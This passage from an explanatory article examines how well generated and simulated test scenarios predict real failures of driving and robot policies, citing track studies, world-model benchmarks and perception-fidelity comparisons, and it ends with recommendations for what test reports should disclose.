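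Suppose a developer tests a policy in 2,000 generated scenarios and expects it to fail 10% of them (200) in reality. The test detects 90% of the real failures outside shared blind spots but only 5% of those inside them. It also raises a false alarm in 10% of the scenarios that the policy would handle correctly.

| | No shared blind spots | Half of the real failures in shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
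| Real failures caught | 180 | 95 |
| Real failures missed | 20 | 105 |
| Sound scenarios that fail the test | 180 | 180 |
| Sound scenarios that pass the test | 1,620 | 1,620 |
| Chance of real failure after a pass | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| Chance of real failure after a failed test | 50% | 35% |

In the last column, the test catches 90 of the 100 failures outside the blind spots and five of the 100 inside them. A pass therefore only lowers the chance of a real failure from 10% to 6.1%, compared with 1.2% without shared blind spots. A failed test raises the chance to about 35%, which is a good reason to investigate but does not prove a fault.

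Improving the test outside the blind spots does little to strengthen the evidence from a pass. Even if the test caught every failure outside them and never raised a false alarm, the chance of a real failure after a pass would still be 5.0%.

One advantage of circular testing may be fewer false alarms, since a system that has trained on a generator's strange asphalt is less likely to fail because of it. If false alarms occurred in 5% of sound scenarios instead of 10%, a failed test would mean a 51% chance of real failure. Engineers should therefore take a system's failures seriously when they occur in scenes from the generator that trained it.

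The example also shows how to divide real trials between failed and passed scenarios. About one in three of the failed scenarios is a real failure, compared with one in 16 of the passed ones, so engineers will find more faults per trial by repeating the failed scenarios. But if they repeat only those, they will never find the 105 real failures that the test missed. Repeating a random sample of 100 passed scenarios would find at least four real failures 86% of the time if half of the real failures lie in shared blind spots, and less than 4% of the time if none do.

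### How often simulated results recur in reality

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues took both failed and passed scenarios from simulation and repeated them on a test track. The result is now old, and it comes from a conventional simulator and a January 2019 version of Baidu's Apollo driving software.

In their scenario, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian hesitates partway across the road. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and how long the pause was. Of 1,294 simulated variations, about 2% were unsafe, meaning the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The team then chose seven variations and ran them with a real car and a pedestrian dummy at a site in California that the simulator reproduced in detail.

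| Result in simulation | Variations | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 5 | 15 | 1 (6.7%) |

In one of the five unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy after its software failed to detect it for at least a second. Both variations that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe at least once on the track, so the simulator was a good guide to where the car might fail.

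The one unsafe run among the safe variations is more worrying. On the track, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, although it had stayed 5.85 metres away in simulation. That simulated margin was wider than in one of the variations the team had classed as robustly safe, so a large margin in simulation did not guarantee safety on the track.

With so few runs, the rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 91% for the first and 0.2% to 32% for the second, and repeated runs of one variation are not fully independent. Some of the disagreement also comes from the track, where a person started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown, so its timing did not exactly match the simulation. Nothing in the study suggests that Apollo had trained on the simulator's output. In a circular test, the share of passed scenarios that fail in reality could be higher.

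The 1,294 variations also show why passing one version of a listed scenario is weak evidence. A variation picked at random would have been safe about 98% of the time, and the team found no simple rule for finding the unsafe ones with a few hand-picked tests.

Failures found with a generative model can recur in reality. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes tests in generated tabletop scenes containing a hazard that the robot could recognise only by combining the image with the instruction. When told to grab a red block quickly, the policy moved the gripper into contact with a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. However, the paper does not report how often failures recurred in such reconstructions, or any check of scenes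 that the policy passed. The results therefore do not show how many hazards the model misses or how many of the failures it predicts are false alarms.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) examined more systematically whether world models reproduce the way policies fail. For the main results, the researchers ran five policies on 20 tasks in the RoboTwin simulator and in seven world models, with 50 episodes per policy and task. They labelled each failure as a planning error, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the correct object.

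The world models' estimates of how often a policy made each kind of error were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. Two runs of the simulator differed by only six points, so chance explains little of this gap. In a task that involved arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of the simulator's episodes, but in only 6% of those in the world model DreamDojo. In DreamDojo it failed most often while placing a block, so an engineer who relied on that model would have worked on placing when the main problem was grasping.

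A world model can correctly predict that a policy fails at a task, but for the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues compared frequencies rather than matching individual failures. Their reference was also a simulator, so their work does not give a rate at which failures transfer to reality. No published driving study appears to have repeated both failures and passes from a generative model on a track, although companies may have done this privately.

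### Errors on matched images

Perception tests allow a stricter comparison because a generator can recreate a real image with the same objects in the same places. If the recreation is faithful, a perception model should make the same mistakes on both images.

Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, compared real and generated images as tests of a network that assigns each pixel of a street scene to a class, such as road or person. They took 500 labelled images from the Cityscapes dataset and gave only the labels to vid2vid, an early video generator, which produced a matching image for each. They scored the network by the overlap between the area it assigned to a class and the true area. For cars and people, the scores on real and generated images had a correlation of about 0.7, which they call surprisingly strong.

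For the average score across all classes, the correlation between generated and real images was only 0.40, so the score on the generated image accounts for about 16% of the variation in the score on the real one. The kinds of error also differed. Simple rules based only on features of the errors could usually identify whether the network's input was a real or a generated image.

The tested network, the generator and the real comparison images all came from Cityscapes. Any situation missing from that dataset was missing from both sides of the comparison, so even a correlation of 1 would not have ruled out failures in those situations.

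An average score can also hide which objects a detector misses. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, propose judging a generated image by whether it leads to the same safety-relevant mistakes as the real one. A detector may miss a car 200 metres away in one image and find it in the other without any consequence for safety, but a nearby car matters. They count two kinds of disagreement:

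- the detector misses a relevant object in the real image but finds it in the generated copy, so the test hides a real failure
- the detector finds the object in the real image but misses it in the copy, so the test raises a false alarm

In a test with 90 KITTI images, three sets of generated copies and three detectors, every combination produced at least 105 disagreements, more than one per image. An object's size in the image served as a crude measure of its relevance. Adjusting the copies' contrast, brightness and sharpness made a difference of 3% to 19% between the worst and best settings, and the best setting varied with the detector. A test generator tuned to one detector may therefore be less accurate for the detector that replaces it.

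Cheng and colleagues chose the settings and measured the improvement on the same 90 images, so the gain could be smaller on new ones. They also combine the two kinds of disagreement in their results. A developer needs separate figures, because hidden failures make a pass less reliable as evidence, while false alarms do the same to a failed test.

Researchers who tried the image generator DALL-E 3 could not control the number and positions of vehicles precisely enough to match individual objects. Newer driving generators accept detailed layouts, which should make this matching easier, though an object in the layout may still be missing from the image.

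Some disagreements come from the labels. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (2024), Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO compared KITTI with Virtual KITTI 2, a more realistic version of the rendered copy described earlier. In a forest scene, both datasets had 1,413 labelled vehicles, but the detector made 1,022 apparent false alarms on the real images and 267 on the rendered ones. Inspection showed that many objects in the real images were missing from the copy. Elsewhere in KITTI, some "false alarms" were real, partly hidden cars that the annotators had not labelled. Engineers should inspect such cases before blaming the detector or the generator.

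### The best case for generated tests

The strongest argument for generated tests is that some events have no acceptable alternative. Nobody can repeatedly put a person's hand under a fast-moving gripper to see what the robot does. Physical props help, but they can't reproduce every hazard, and a test with broken glass or a hot stove may damage the robot. In the worked example, even the test with shared blind spots found 95 of the 200 real failures. Without it, the developer would have found none of those 95 before real trials began.

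Generated tests can also repeat a scene exactly. In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, five runs of one variation gave minimum distances between 3.4 and 14.4 metres, so it would take many runs to detect a modest improvement in the software. In a simulator, the old and new versions can face the same pedestrian at the same moment. The results may still vary a little, as they did when Fremont and colleagues repeated identical simulations, because the driving software did not always behave the same way. Fixing the random seed gives similar control over a generator, but it also repeats the generator's errors.

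A third advantage is that engineers can change one factor, such as the weather or the position of an object, and keep everything else the same. On real roads, rain often comes with darker skies and different traffic. However, the generator may exaggerate the effect of one factor and understate that of another.

TNO's own dataset shows both errors. Fokkinga and colleagues filmed a junction in Eindhoven in four conditions and rebuilt it in a game engine, which is a conventional simulator rather than a generative model. These are the average precision scores of the smaller of their two detectors:

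| Condition | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Daylight, rain | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Night | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Night, rain | 0.53 | 0.38 |

In the simulation, darkness lowered the score by 0.19, and rain at night had almost no further effect. In the real images, darkness lowered it by 0.03, and rain at night lowered it by another 0.11. Engineers who used the simulation to decide what to fix would have concentrated on dry nights. The real figures come from 60 frames per condition, but the simulated effect of darkness is about six times as large as the real one.

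Conversely, world models can make a policy look less sensitive to changes in a scene than it is. Zhang and colleagues changed the position, angle or size of an object in small steps until a policy's success rate in RoboTwin changed by at least 30 percentage points from one step to the next. They then ran the 60 resulting pairs of scenes in each of the seven world models. In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95%), the world model understated the change. When a bottle's angle changed from −60 to −80 degrees, one policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Two world models predicted a fall of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement.

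The choice of scenes partly explains why these errors are so one-sided. When the true change is close to 100 points, a world model can hardly overstate it. The study included only pairs with a large change in the reference simulator, so it doesn't show how often world models predict a sharp drop where none exists. Still, even the best model for each factor correctly predicted which scene in a pair was harder only 59% of the time for angle, 69% for position and 76% for size.

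One-factor tests are therefore better for choosing what to test in the real world than for measuring how much a factor matters. Fokkinga and colleagues similarly recommend simulation for stress tests and for finding difficult conditions, so that developers know where to collect real data, but they found no way to validate a simulated test without real data.

### What a test report should disclose

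Readers of a test report can judge its claims only if they know how the system and the test are related. Whatever the law requires, a report on generated tests should state:

- the base model, version and training data of the training generator and the test generator, and of the tested system if it started from a pretrained model
- any recordings, simulators, label sources or traffic models that these have in common
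- which judge decided the outcomes, whether it also rewarded the policy in training, and how often it mistakes failures for successes and successes for failures
- the size of the real comparison set, when and where the developer collected it, how they chose the cases, and what else they have used it for
- how many policies, saved versions and settings the developer tried before choosing the one in the report
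- how many failed and how many passed scenarios the developer repeated in reality, and the results for each kind of situation

The number of policies matters because the best of many scores is partly luck, as in the earlier example with 100 equally good policies.

Developers may object that a list of training data would reveal trade secrets. They could give the full list to an independent assessor in confidence and publish only the overlaps, for example that both generators were trained on the same fleet's recordings. A developer that uses another company's base model may not know what data that model was trained on. The developer should then state this in the report, because readers might otherwise assume there is no overlap.

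Such a report could be short and still allow useful calculations. Imagine that the developer in the worked example discloses that the policy failed 275 of 2,000 generated scenarios and passed 1,725, and that the same generator had supplied some of its training data. The developer then repeated 60 failed and 100 passed scenarios on a track, chosen at random, and the policy failed 21 and six of them respectively. A reader can estimate the real failure rate across the 2,000 scenarios:

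$$\frac{275 \times \tfrac{21}{60} + 1725 \times \tfrac{6}{100}}{2000} \approx 0.10$$

The estimated real failure rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The generated failure rate was higher, almost 14%, so the generated test did not inflate the overall score. But about half of the estimated real failures are in scenarios that the policy passed in the generated test. Readers can work this out only because the developer repeated some of those scenarios.
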